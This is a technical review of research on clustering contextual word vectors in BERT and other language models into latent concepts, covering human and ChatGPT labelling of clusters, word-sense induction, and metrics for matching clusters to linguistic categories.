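Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) used a different design in *Beyond Linear Concepts* and found no such imbalance. They clustered token vectors from newer models and had a language model classify each cluster as syntactic, semantic, mixed or unclear. Across all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, 45.7% of clusters were semantic and 45.1% syntactic. In Qwen3-8B, 39.8% were semantic and 53.2% syntactic. They sampled token positions from Wikipedia text, used an algorithm that leaves scattered vectors out of every cluster, and looked at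 all layers instead of only the last, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the models alone. Still, the 152 to 1 ratio clearly doesn't hold for language models in general.

### What people found in the clusters

Two of the most informative clusters contain decimal numbers. One has percentages, as in "2.4 percent", and the other has amounts of money, as in "2.4 million dollars". A part-of-speech tagger tags both as cardinal numbers. The numbers look alike, so BERT must have used the context to separate them. The two clusters are siblings in the tree, so the next merge there would combine them into a single group of decimals.

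The annotators labelled these numbers as coming after a currency symbol or before a word ending in "-illion". BERT may group them because it has a concept of money, but a simpler possibility is that it groups them by their neighbouring words. Attention mixes those words into each vector, so a number next to "million" may end up near other numbers next to "million" without any further knowledge of money. We can't tell from the clusters which explanation is right.

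In other clusters, form and grammar coincide. One contains superlatives ending in "-est", and another contains hyphenated adjectives. Nearly any rule that picks out "-est" words in English news also picks out superlatives, so the annotators gave the first cluster both labels. A cluster of superlatives that also included "best" and "worst" but left out "forest" would be better evidence that the grouping is based on grammar.

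The cluster of places in Germany is harder to explain by the form of the words, because places in France have a separate cluster despite sharing the same capitalization and part of speech. Some German place names share endings such as "-burg", but the simplest explanation is that BERT's vectors encode which country a place is in, or at least which words tend to appear near its name.

Dalvi and colleagues also write that BERT separates land, sea and flying animals, but their data support this less well than their other examples. The list of labels has "land_animal" and "sea_animal" but nothing for flying animals, and the website of the resulting dataset, the Qatar Computing Research Institute's *BERT Concept Net*, shows a group of birds under "land_animal". The sample words for land animals include ants, bees, a cobra and a leopard, but also "Jaws", "Paw" and "Sumatran". The sea animals include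 salmon, trout, catfish, crabs, eel, herring, octopus, oysters and squid. "Seafood" fits this group about as well, since most catfish live in fresh water and people eat nearly everything on the list. The vectors do seem to contain several groups of animals, but the division by habitat may come from the annotators.

### Clusters that follow social groups

One cluster combines words for female relatives, such as "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt", with job words such as "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". Dalvi and colleagues point out that the sentences these words came from often don't mention anyone's sex; one is a headline that praises the "good housekeeping" of welfare staff. They conclude that BERT learned from its training data to associate these jobs with women.

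This is plausible, because words from similar contexts get similar vectors, and the books and encyclopedia articles in BERT's training data probably mention more female than male housekeepers. But the cluster is weaker evidence than it looks. "Maid" belongs in the group by definition, since it means a female servant. The other words might be grouped because they describe people who look after a home or children, in which case the annotators' label, "feminine", doesn't explain the grouping. Comparing these words with "butler", "gardener" and "nurse" would help separate the two explanations. For example, if BERT grouped "nurse" with "aunt" but put "butler" elsewhere, that would suggest the grouping is based on gender. Dalvi and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and they didn't check how often the training text links these jobs to women.

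Names also form clusters by demographic group. "Musa", in the list of footballers "Bookings: Dzagoev, Schennikov, Musa, Akinfeev", falls into a cluster that the annotators called Muslim names and that Dalvi and colleagues connect with the Arab region. Nothing in the sentence indicates where the player comes from, and the other names belong to players for a Russian club. He is probably Ahmed Musa, a Nigerian who played for the same club, so the regional association is wrong for him. The vector evidently depends more on what BERT learned about the name than on this sentence.

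Dalvi and colleagues warn that a loan program should not rely on the background of an applicant's name. Their clusters show that information about background is present in the vectors and easy to extract, but not whether a loan program built on BERT would use it. To test that, someone would have to change the name and see whether the decision changes.

### From 279 clusters to a dataset

The hand-labelled clusters contain relatively few occurrences of each word. To get more, Dalvi and colleagues took 2 million new sentences from the same news collection and assigned words in them to the existing clusters. Because the nearest centroid had proved a poor guide, they used a logistic regression classifier, which computes a probability for each cluster $i$ from a word's vector $x$:

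$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot x + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot x + b_j}}$$

The clusters' irregular shapes may not be the only reason centroids failed. The nearest centroid is the one with the highest value of $\mu_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_i \rVert^2$, which is the same kind of score as in logistic regression, but with $w_i$ fixed at $\mu_i$ and $b_i$ at $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_i \rVert^2$. Both methods therefore produce flat boundaries between clusters, but logistic regression learns the position and tilt of each boundary. It can give less weight to a dimension that varies a lot without separating the clusters, and it can handle clusters that are stretched in one direction or differ in size.

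The classifier reached a precision of 75% on held-out data, measured against the clusters from Ward's method, not human judgement. To reduce errors, Dalvi and colleagues kept only assignments with a probability of at least 0.97. This left 997,195 labelled words, an average of 5,731 per label, in a dataset they called BERT ConceptNet. If sentences averaged about 20 tokens, the researchers discarded or skipped more than 97% of the text.

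They give no precision for the words that passed the threshold. It should be higher than 75%, but the held-out test doesn't measure one source of error. The classifier learned only from the annotated clusters, and many words in the new sentences belong to one of the 721 clusters that nobody annotated. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, such a word can still get a high probability for an annotated cluster it merely resembles.

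QCRI now lists 1.7 million labelled tokens in 635,000 sentences, with 219 concepts, and says the dataset is growing. In a sample sentence about Arsène Wenger's farewell, "Emirates" and "Arsenal" both have labels for sport and the United Kingdom. "Emirates" is the name of a stadium in this sentence, so its labels fit that meaning rather than the more common one of a country or an airline. Most other words in the sentence have no label.

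### Nineteen neurons for one set of names

To demonstrate the dataset, Dalvi and colleagues looked for neurons that encode a narrow concept, where a neuron is one position in the model's vectors. They took the 2,748 occurrences labelled as Muslim names and an equal number of other words, and used 80% of the data for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. They searched for the smallest set of neurons that is enough to recognize the concept, using Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which ranks neurons by their weights in a linear classifier. They needed 19 neurons for Muslim names, compared with 74 for the general category "person" from a standard dataset with semantic tags.

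They take this as a sign that BERT has specialized neurons for fine-grained concepts, but there are simpler explanations. The 2,748 occurrences come from only 106 different words, about 26 each, so with a random split nearly every name in the test set would also appear in the training set. A classifier can do well by recognizing those 106 words, while "person" covers a far larger variety. The task was also easy because the negative examples were randomly chosen words, most of which are not names. A fairer test would use names from other groups instead.

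The data are also partly circular. A linear classifier chose these occurrences using the same model's vectors, and kept only those it labelled with at least 97% confidence. This makes it unsurprising that another linear classifier can pick them out with few neurons.

### ChatGPT as a labeller

Human labelling covered 279 clusters in one layer of one model. Mousi and colleagues used ChatGPT to label 39,000 clusters, which they released as QCRI's *Transformers Concept Net*. They grouped the vectors from each layer of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ALBERT and XLM-RoBERTa into 600 clusters. Each model has 13 layers, including the embedding layer. They gave ChatGPT only the list of words in a cluster, without the sentences, and asked for a short label. They set its temperature to 0 to make the answers as repeatable as possible.

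Three evaluators checked ChatGPT's labels for the BERT clusters that people had already labelled. For each cluster, they saw a word cloud, some sample sentences and the label from ChatGPT.

| Question | Majority answers | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the label acceptable? | 244 yes, 25 no | 0.71 |
| If acceptable, is it accurate or imprecise? | 181 accurate, 60 imprecise | 0.34 |
| Is it better than the human label? | 82 better, 121 equal, 58 worse, 8 without a majority | 0.56 |

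Mousi and colleagues stress that 90.7% of ChatGPT's labels were acceptable and that 75.5% were at least as good as the human ones. But a majority of evaluators found the label accurate for 181 of 269 clusters, or 67%, and they agreed with each other least on this question. The comparison with human labels also wasn't blind. Evaluators could easily tell the two kinds apart because the human labels were strings of codes and ChatGPT's were ordinary phrases, and they may have preferred ChatGPT's because they were more readable.

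The total of 269 is also ten short of the original 279. People labelled 26 clusters as uninterpretable in this comparison and 36 in the original study, so the ten missing clusters were probably all uninterpretable. Leaving them out made the task a little easier.

The human label was better than ChatGPT's in 58 cases. In 10 of them, a content filter blocked the request, such as one for a cluster of words about crime and assault. The filter also stopped ChatGPT from labelling a cluster of racial slurs, which is a serious limitation for anyone looking for bias in a model. In 8 cases, the words shared a form or a grammatical role but no meaning, and ChatGPT invented a topic. For example, it labelled a group of third-person singular verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles". Across all clusters, ChatGPT gave a semantic label to 85.5% and a lexical label to only 1.1%, while people gave a semantic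 label to 68.4%.

A third group of errors arose because the prompt included no sentences. ChatGPT gave clusters of percentages, sums of money and baseball scores much the same label, "numerical data", and so lost the distinction that made these clusters of decimals interesting. When Mousi and colleagues added ten sentences to the prompt, ChatGPT labelled these clusters correctly, and 11 of the 40 remaining errors disappeared (9 of 38 according to an appendix). Adding sentences didn't help with a cluster of American rock bands.

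Prompts that ask for a shared string of letters fixed all the errors on lexical clusters, and a prompt that asks about parts of speech helped with grammatical clusters. But a researcher has to guess the type of relation beforehand to choose the right prompt, and clustering was supposed to make that guess unnecessary. Yu and colleagues later used a single prompt that asks about semantic, structural, lexical and topical relations together.

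ChatGPT sometimes labelled clusters better than people did. For one cluster, the annotators wrote only "hyphenated", while ChatGPT wrote "US political party affiliations by state and district". Both labels can be true, but ChatGPT's is more useful.

Mousi and colleagues also trained probes to recognize the newly labelled concepts. For 17 concepts in BERT, accuracy was between 94% and 100%. This high accuracy doesn't validate the labels, because a probe learns which words are in the cluster and would score the same if the cluster had another name. Accuracy was also only 6 to 29 percentage points higher than on a control task with random labels.

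### Labels for groups without unity

ChatGPT labelled 21 of the 26 clusters that human annotators had found uninterpretable. Mousi and colleagues count this as a success and credit ChatGPT's ability to process large amounts of text. They are probably right about some clusters. For example, anyone can check the label "US State Abbreviations" against the list of words, and the annotators may have missed it. The label "Education-related terms" is much less specific, and a person who reads it before the words can find support for it in many lists. If the annotators were right about the 26 clusters, ChatGPT labelled 21 meaningless groups.

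*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how a language model can write a fluent label for an incoherent group, and how a person may then rate the label as reasonable without checking whether they would have come up with it themselves. The evaluators in the ChatGPT study faced this risk because they saw the label before they judged it.

That paper's remedy was to filter the groups before naming them. It clustered about 14 million short descriptions of text, rather than a model's internal vectors, into 80,000 groups. A language model then scored the coherence of words from the centre of each group, from its edge and from a random sample. About 17,000 groups (21%) scored too low and were removed. Checking the edge is useful because a group can have a clear core and a mixed remainder. But the same language model scored the groups and wrote the labels, so it may miss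 the same problems in both tasks. The paper acknowledges that only people can judge whether its labels are meaningful to people, and describes a separate human study to test this.

Another approach is to test whether a label identifies its group. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025), annotators saw some papers from a cluster and had to pick its label from a list that also contained random labels. They chose correctly for 78% of the clusters in plant biology and 90% in artificial intelligence when the labels were descriptive. Many of ChatGPT's labels for word clusters would fail such a test if the alternatives came from similar clusters. Mousi and colleagues list 13 noun clusters from a version of BERT trained for part-of-speech tagging, and ChatGPT labelled ten of them "Nouns", which is correct but doesn't explain how the ten differ.

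*The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) checks labels without human judges. The labels are for features of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned features. A language model labels a feature from texts that activate it and texts that don't, then uses the label to predict which texts in a new mix of both kinds activate the feature. To test a cluster's label this way, one would hold back some of the cluster's members during labelling, mix them with words from outside, and have the model use the label to pick out the members.

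A label's precision depends heavily on the outside words used to test it. For example, a cluster of 20 decimals used for money might be labelled "numerical data". If the outside words are 20 chosen at random, almost none are numbers, so the label's precision is close to 100%. If they are 20 percentages, the label fits all 40 words and its precision is 50%. The label describes the cluster's members correctly in both tests, but only the second shows that it misses what separates them from the sibling cluster. A label for words that have nothing in common should do badly even against random words.

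Readers can also mistake unchecked labels for human ones. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, lists the ChatGPT study among works that determine correct labels with the help of human annotators. But people rated ChatGPT's labels for only 269 clusters in one layer of BERT, and the dataset has 39,000 clusters.

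## One word in several clusters: senses and other facets

The annotators who labelled BERT's clusters judged whether the words in each cluster belong together. They didn't check whether the algorithm had divided the occurrences of a single word correctly. A cluster of music genres looks coherent as a list of words even if half the occurrences of "metal" in it refer to steel. Reading clusters as facets of a word requires evidence that the word is used differently in different clusters and the same way within each cluster.

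Most of this evidence comes from word-sense induction, a task in which a program sorts a word's occurrences into senses without using a dictionary. Researchers then compare the groups with senses that people assigned. They often use SemCor, a corpus in which each content word has a sense label from WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms.

### Clustering one word alone or all words together

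Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024), in *To Word Senses and Beyond*, distinguish local clustering, which sorts the occurrences of one word, from global clustering, which sorts the occurrences of all words at once. In their example, a local clustering of "trial" can separate the court case in "a fair trial" from the contest in "a trial of skill". It can't show that the contest sense of "trial" means the same as "test" in "a test of strength", because it includes only occurrences of "trial". A global clustering can put those two occurrences together. Liétard and colleagues call the search for such shared meanings concept induction.

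Studies of latent concepts use global clustering, with one threshold for all words, so two similar senses of a word may stay in the same cluster. Local clustering, which handles each word separately, can make finer divisions, but the researcher needs a way to choose the number of clusters for each word. If the number is the same for every word, the algorithm also splits words with only one sense, such as "hotel".

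### Several vectors per word

Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, tested whether local clusters are useful for predicting human judgements. They collected up to 100 sentences for each word from the British National Corpus. At each of BERT's 12 layers, they divided the word's vectors with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $K$ centroids and then recalculates the centroids until they settle. The $K$ centroids $\pi_1(w), \dots, \pi_K(w)$ then represent the word $w$. The similarity of two words is the cosine between their closest centroids:

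$$\text{MaxSim}(w, w') = \max_{j,k} \cos\big(\pi_j(w), \pi_k(w')\big)$$

"Bishop" can therefore be close to "rabbi" through one centroid and to "rook" through another. At its best setting, five centroids per word in the ninth layer, this measure had a correlation of 0.61 with human similarity ratings on a standard set of 999 word pairs. The best earlier word vectors derived from contextual models had reached 0.55. The last layer was best for predicting relatedness, as between "car" and "gasoline", with a correlation of 0.79 on a set of 3,000 pairs.

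Clustering helped most in the upper layers, where context influences the vectors more. It worsened predictions of relatedness from the third to eighth layers.

Averaging all of a word's occurrences evidently loses information that several centroids preserve, but the centroids don't have to correspond to senses to preserve it. Pooling the centroids from every $K$ between 1 and 9 gave about the same results as the best single $K$, so the method works without a correct division of the word. Chronis and Erk note that the groups often follow idioms, grammatical roles or typical situations.

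### Can the vectors show how ambiguous a word is?

In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) compared 418 words that have one WordNet sense with 418 that have several, using ten SemCor sentences per word. For each ambiguous word, they built one set of sentences with a single sense, one random set, and one with as many senses as possible. Average self-similarity, which measures how similar a word's BERT vectors are across sentences, was highest for the unambiguous words. Among the ambiguous words, it was highest in the single-sense sets and lowest in the sets with as many senses as possible, so the vectors reflect differences in sense.

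The representations of ambiguous words varied more than those of unambiguous ones even when all ten sentences used the same sense. Garí Soler and Apidianaki conclude that BERT learned during training which words are ambiguous. If so, an ambiguous word might spread over several clusters even in a sample that contains only one of its senses. Frequency could also explain the difference, because ambiguous words are much more common. When the researchers matched words for frequency, ambiguous words again varied more, but they ran this check only on the random sets of sentences, not the single-sense ones.

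Word frequency alone also predicts ambiguity well. A classifier using BERT's vectors was 79% accurate at telling whether a word has several senses, while one using only the word's frequency was 77% accurate. With four levels of ambiguity, the accuracies were 49% and 41%, compared with 25% for guessing. Anyone who measures a word's ambiguity by counting its clusters should therefore check that the count adds information beyond frequency.

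Garí Soler and Apidianaki also tested whether BERT's vectors show how easily a word divides into senses. "Rock" is easy because its stone and music senses are far apart, whereas "book" is hard because the object and its content often occur together. Annotators had rated how similar the uses of 56 words were, with ten sentences per word. Garí Soler and Apidianaki clustered each word's vectors and calculated the silhouette score, which had a correlation of 0.69 with how well the annotators agreed on the word. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of the 12 layers. The silhouette score also requires at least two clusters, so the procedure can't identify a word with only one sense, although a low score can show that a word divides badly.

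### Clustering a whole collection

*Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters* (Thompson and Mimno, 2020) uses global clustering to find the topics of a text collection. One of its collections had 1,000 Wikipedia articles with 1.2 million tokens. Thompson and Mimno removed very common and very rare words and divided the rest into up to 500 clusters, using a version of k-means based on cosine similarity.

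One way to find ambiguous words without choosing them by hand is to look for words that are prominent in clusters with very different vocabularies. Among clusters of BERT's representations, "metal" appeared in one with "electron" and "atoms" and in another with "jazz" and "punk". "Land" appeared with "arrived" and "sailed" as a verb and with "property" and "acres" as a noun. A conventional topic model, which groups words by the documents they occur in, also separated the two uses of "metal" but missed the verb "land".

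GPT-2 gave similar results, except in its last layer, where the clusters were nearly all alike. Thompson and Mimno had expected this because the vectors there lie in a narrow cone. RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, did poorly in all three layers they tried. Some of its clusters contained just one word or its forms, such as "game", "games" and "Game", and most other words ended up in broad, overlapping groups.

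Thompson and Mimno found no clear cause for RoBERTa's poor results. They think its way of splitting words is unlikely to be the cause, because GPT-2 splits them the same way. Rogue dimensions may contribute, but they didn't test this. RoBERTa probably does distinguish the uses of a word, since it does better than BERT on many language tasks, but in a way that the distances between its vectors don't show clearly.

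The examples of "metal" and "land" show that a global clustering can separate a word's uses, but measuring how often it does so correctly requires text with sense labels.

### Combining local and global clustering

Liétard and colleagues used 52,997 SemCor occurrences of 1,560 nouns, each occurring at least ten times. For each occurrence, they averaged the vectors from layers 14 to 17 of the 24-layer BERT Large, which worked best on a small part of the data. They first clustered each noun's vectors separately, then averaged the vectors in each of these local clusters and clustered the averages across all nouns. The second clustering can correct a needless split by merging two local clusters of the same noun, but it can't divide a local cluster that mixes senses.

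They scored the results with a measure called BCubed. Take an occurrence $o$ in cluster $C(o)$, and let $S(o)$ be the set of the word's occurrences with the same sense as $o$. Precision $P$ is the average share of an occurrence's cluster that has its sense, and recall $R$ is the average share of its sense that is in its cluster:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_o \frac{|C(o) \cap S(o)|}{|C(o)|}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_o \frac{|C(o) \cap S(o)|}{|S(o)|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

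A related version, used for concept induction, compares groups of words instead of groups of occurrences. The agglomerative methods in the table merge clusters, as Ward's method does.

| Method | Concepts, all data | Concepts shared by several nouns | Senses of each noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per noun | 0.61 | 0.50 | not reported |
| Local k-means | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Local agglomerative | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
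| Global agglomerative | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Local, then global agglomerative | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Liétard and colleagues argue that the combined method is better than either step alone, but local k-means scored highest for concepts in the full data. This is because 88% of the concepts occur with only one noun, so linking nouns brings little benefit and some risk of linking the wrong ones. The global methods are clearly better for concepts that several nouns share.

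The results for single nouns are more encouraging for latent concepts. Global clustering separated senses slightly better than local agglomerative clustering, even though Liétard and colleagues had tuned it to find concepts, not senses. The number of clusters a noun fell into also correlated more strongly with its number of labelled senses (0.53, compared with 0.04 for the local version). They suggest that including other words helps when each noun has few occurrences, here about 34 on average. They don't know whether the advantage would persist with hundreds of occurrences per noun.

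In a manual check of 50 clusters with two nouns each, 42% contained synonyms and 24% near-synonyms. Another 26% contained words that were only related, such as "man" and "woman", and 8% made no sense. Among clusters of four or more nouns, the share with synonyms fell to 17%, so most of the larger clusters contain words that are more loosely related than synonyms.

### The case for leaving words undivided

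The table gives no sense score for putting all occurrences of a noun into one cluster, and this baseline is hard to beat. Suppose a word occurs ten times, eight times in one sense and twice in another. A single cluster has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.68, so $F_1$ is 0.81. If an algorithm separates the two senses perfectly but also splits the common one into two groups of four, precision is 1 but recall is only 0.6. Its $F_1$ is 0.75, lower than the single cluster's, even though it separated the senses.

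Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested this baseline of one cluster per word on a sample of SemCor that keeps the natural proportion of ambiguous to unambiguous nouns, verbs and adjectives. Older test sets contained mostly ambiguous words, which made clustering look more useful. On the new sample, the baseline scored 73.6 out of 100. Agglomerative clustering of BERT Large's vectors scored 71.1, and no method that worked without a dictionary scored higher than the baseline. They point out that Liétard and colleagues' score of 0.80 gives every noun equal weight, whereas such scores usually weight each word by its number of occurrences. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable.

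When Mosolova and colleagues added up to 150 unlabelled sentences per word before clustering, the score rose to 73.6, equal to the baseline. This suggests that the 10 or 20 occurrences per word in most latent-concept studies are too few to separate senses well. Only methods that used Wiktionary, an online dictionary, beat the baseline, scoring 76.0 against 74.4 on a held-out part of the sample.

They also asked generative models to sort the sentences directly. GPT-4o scored 66.9, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 64.2. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The scores also measure how well a model follows an instruction, which may not reflect what its vectors contain.

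The baseline could be this strong even if BERT's vectors contain information about senses, because the average word in the sample has about two senses, one of which is usually dominant, and the score penalizes every unnecessary split. But given the baseline's strength, a word's presence in several clusters is weak evidence that it has several senses unless someone checks the sentences.

### Facets that are not dictionary senses

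A split that counts as an error in these tests can still reflect a real difference in use. *Probing visualizations of neural word embeddings for lexicographic use* (Tóth and Abdelzaher, 2023) clustered BERT vectors for four words, taken from dictionary examples and 1,000 corpus sentences per word. The best division of "mouth" had two clusters, which followed genre more than meaning. One consisted mostly of sentences from romantic fiction, and the other contained all five dictionary senses, including the mouth of a river and a mouth to feed.

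The researchers reduced the vectors for "risk" to two dimensions and found ten clusters, which differed in grammar, phrasing and subject matter. One contained the verb, another the phrase "at risk", and another mostly business and financial risks. These groups are useful to a lexicographer, but some may be artifacts of the reduction. The silhouette scores of the original vectors were low and showed no preferred number of clusters. The reduction method, t-SNE, preserves small neighbourhoods better than the overall layout and can make continuous variation look like separate groups.

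A word's position in the sentence can also define a cluster. Dalvi and colleagues found that 35 of 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer consisted almost entirely of words at the start of a sentence. A name that occurs both at the start of sentences and elsewhere may therefore fall into two clusters, even if its meaning is the same.

The opposite problem is that related senses may not separate at all. Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, studied nouns such as "newspaper", which can mean an organization, a printed object or its content. People rated the similarity of two uses on a scale from 0 to 1. BERT Large's cosine similarities in its last layer follow the same order, but the gap between same and related senses is small:

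| Two uses of a word | Human rating | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Different but related senses | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Unrelated meanings | 0.17 | 0.44 |

Clusters of these vectors reliably separated unrelated meanings and some kinds of related senses, but consistently failed to separate other kinds. Human raters also judged related senses to be fairly similar, which suggests that these failures are only partly the model's fault.

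### One occurrence, one cluster

Ward's method and k-means are hard clustering methods, so they assign each occurrence of a word to one cluster and capture only one facet of it. In "The newspaper got wet from the rain and wasn't very interesting", the word "newspaper" refers to both the object and its content, so a hard clustering has to drop one of these senses. Haber and Poesio asked people to rate sentences that combine two uses of a word in this way. Combinations of related senses scored 0.64 for acceptability, compared with 0.83 for the same sense and 0.41 for unrelated meanings, so many such sentences are fairly normal English.

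An occurrence of a word with one clear sense still has other properties. *ICA Lens* (2026) splits a model's vectors into statistically independent components. For one occurrence of "bank", the active components included several related to finance and one for words that follow "a". A hard clustering puts this occurrence in only one cluster, based on the properties that most affect distance. Overlapping features, such as those of sparse autoencoders, can represent several properties at once, though *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 18 to 32% of the active features per layer in GPT-2 don't distinguish the senses of a word.

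### Larger generative models

Generative models like GPT-2 attend only to earlier words. *ICA Lens* gives an example in which a text first mentions a bank with vaults and then "a bank of earth holding the river in place". At the second "bank", finance components are still active because the model hasn't yet reached "earth". A clustering might put this occurrence with the financial ones, but that wouldn't show that the model misunderstands the sentence. Haber and Poesio dropped GPT-2 from their study because all their sentences began with "The" and the target word, so the model would have had only "The" as earlier context.

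*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares pairs of sentences that use the same word in two senses. The study tested GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In all three, the word's two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together. In Qwen, the median cosine distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones and fell to 0.42 in the late ones. But the models' next-word predictions differed most in the late layers. Scott and colleagues conclude that clustering late-layer vectors can miss distinctions that the model still uses.

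Their experiment doesn't isolate meaning, though. One pair contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In the first sentence, the model has processed only "The" before it reaches "bank", so the vector for "bank" can't represent a riverbank in particular. The distance between the two "bank" vectors partly reflects the different preceding words.

Scott and colleagues included a control in which a word changes position between two sentences made of the same words, as in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances in this control were less than half as large. But the relevant comparison is the distance between a word's vectors when it has the same meaning in two unrelated sentences, which this control doesn't measure.

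They also swapped the word's vector between the two sentences. In the late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next words then matched the sentence the vector came from. This is almost inevitable, because a generative model computes its next-word prediction from that vector.

The BERT studies give better support for avoiding the last layer. Chronis and Erk predicted similarity best from layers 8 to 10 of 12, and Liétard and colleagues found concepts best in layers 14 to 17 of 24. The hand-labelled clusters come from BERT's last layer, which may not be the best layer for finding senses.

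### What the latent-concept studies measure

In the original studies of latent concepts, Dalvi and colleagues measured whether people find a cluster meaningful and whether its members share a category, but not how often the uses of one word end up in the right clusters. Some of these categories depend on context. For example, a tagger assigned a part of speech to each occurrence, so a cluster that matches "verb" can't contain many occurrences of "trump" as a name. But for WordNet categories, they used a fixed list of words, so an occurrence of "bank" counts as a match whether the sentence is about money or a river.

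Sajjad and colleagues compare the set of distinct words in a cluster with the set of words in a category. Their measure ignores how many occurrences of a word the cluster contains, and which ones. Two clusters could exchange half their occurrences of "bank" without changing the score.

Evidence from word-sense induction suggests that "trump", Yu and colleagues' example, is an easy case, because the verb and the surname differ in grammar as well as meaning. When a noun has related senses, the cluster an occurrence falls in is a much less reliable guide to which sense is meant.

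Liétard and colleagues' global clustering comes closest to a direct test, but it covers only nouns, uses a larger BERT and doesn't compare its sense results with a baseline that keeps each word in one cluster. A better test would add SemCor sentences to the news sample, run Ward's method with the usual 1,000 clusters, and compare how well each word's clusters match its sense labels with how well a single cluster would. Labels for topic, grammatical role and sentence position would show which of the splits that don't match senses follow one of these facets instead.

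## Matching clusters to linguistic categories, layer by layer

People can read through a few hundred clusters, but seven models with twelve layers and 1,000 clusters per layer produce 84,000. To compare layers and models, researchers automatically label the words with standard linguistic categories and count the clusters in which nearly all members share a category. The counts depend heavily on the words in the sample and on how the researchers define a match.

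### Alignment and coverage

A cluster aligns with a human-defined concept, such as "past-tense verb", if at least a fraction $\theta$ of its members belong to that concept. For example, if 37 of a cluster's 40 tokens (92.5%) are past-tense verbs, the cluster aligns with that concept at the 90% threshold that Dalvi and colleagues and Sajjad and colleagues use, but not at the 95% threshold in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) and the later work of Hawasly and colleagues.

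Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of clusters and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of human-defined concepts. Hawasly and colleagues calculate two shares:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{number of } C \in \mathcal{C} \text{ with } \frac{|C \cap H|}{|C|} \ge \theta \text{ for some } H}{|\mathcal{C}|}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of } H \in \mathcal{H} \text{ with } \frac{|C \cap H|}{|C|} \ge \theta \text{ for some } C}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

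The combined score is the average of the share of clusters that match a category and the share of categories that have at least one matching cluster. For example, in the last layer of a BERT model trained for part-of-speech tagging, 47.8% of the clusters found with Ward's method matched a tag, and 60% of the tags had at least one matching cluster, so the combined score was 0.54.

Both formulas divide by the size of the cluster, so coverage is easier to achieve than its name suggests. If a sample contains 5,000 past-tense verbs, one cluster with 37 of them and three other words covers the category at the 90% threshold, even though more than 99% of the verbs are outside that cluster.

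Sajjad and colleagues print a different formula, which divides the number of shared words by $J$, defined as the number of words in the human category. By this formula, a cluster matches "noun" only if it contains at least 90% of all the nouns in the sample. An average cluster in their data has 250 occurrences, and the sample probably includes thousands of different nouns, so almost no cluster could match. The definition of $J$ is very likely a mistake, because in their own example of "good" and "great", the match with "adjective" depends on the share of the cluster's words that are adjectives. In the version that Durrani and colleagues published later the same year, $J$ is the size of the cluster. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* still applied the 90% rule to a cluster's tokens in 2025.

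### The categories

Sajjad and colleagues call their procedure ConceptX, a name that the annotation software shares. Like Dalvi and colleagues, they compare the clusters with several sets of categories:

| Set | Examples | Can a word's label change with the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (48 tags) | past-tense verb, plural noun | yes |
| Semantic tags (73) | person, country or city, month | yes |
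| Chunks (22 tags) | first word of a noun phrase | yes |
| CCG supertags (1,272) | a word like "in" that combines with a noun phrase on its right to form a prepositional phrase | yes |
| WordNet classes | nouns for food, verbs of motion | no |
| LIWC word lists | religion, family, the body | no |
| Affixes and n-grams | words that contain "ful" or "ace" | no |
| Casing | words with a capital first letter | no |
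| Sentence position | first word, last word | yes |

CCG (combinatory categorial grammar) gives each word a tag that specifies what it can combine with, which is why its tag set is so large. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) consists of word lists that psychologists compiled to study personality and health. An n-gram here is any string of two or more letters, whether or not it means anything.

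For the first four sets, the researchers trained classifiers on hand-labelled text and used them to tag the news sample. For WordNet and LIWC, they looked up each word in the corresponding list.

### How many clusters match

Dalvi and colleagues found that 30% of the 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer match a part of speech and 23% match a casing pattern. Fewer match semantic tags (9.6%), CCG supertags (8.7%), chunks (6.3%), WordNet (3.9%), or LIWC, n-grams and suffixes (2% or less each). A cluster can match more than one category. For example, a cluster of German towns counts as both proper nouns and capitalized words. When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share of clusters matching a part of speech rose from 30% to 50%.

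Sajjad and colleagues compared seven models, all from 2018 to 2020 and small by current standards. BERT has about 110 million parameters, while Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion. The table gives the share of clusters that match a linguistic category, averaged over layers. The coarse versions reduce the part-of-speech tags to 27 and the semantic tags to 15.

| Model | Any category | Any category, coarse tags | Part of speech | Part of speech, coarse |
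|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% | 17% | 39% |
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 61.5% | 13% | 42% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% | 18% | 43% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 63.6% | 16% | 43% |
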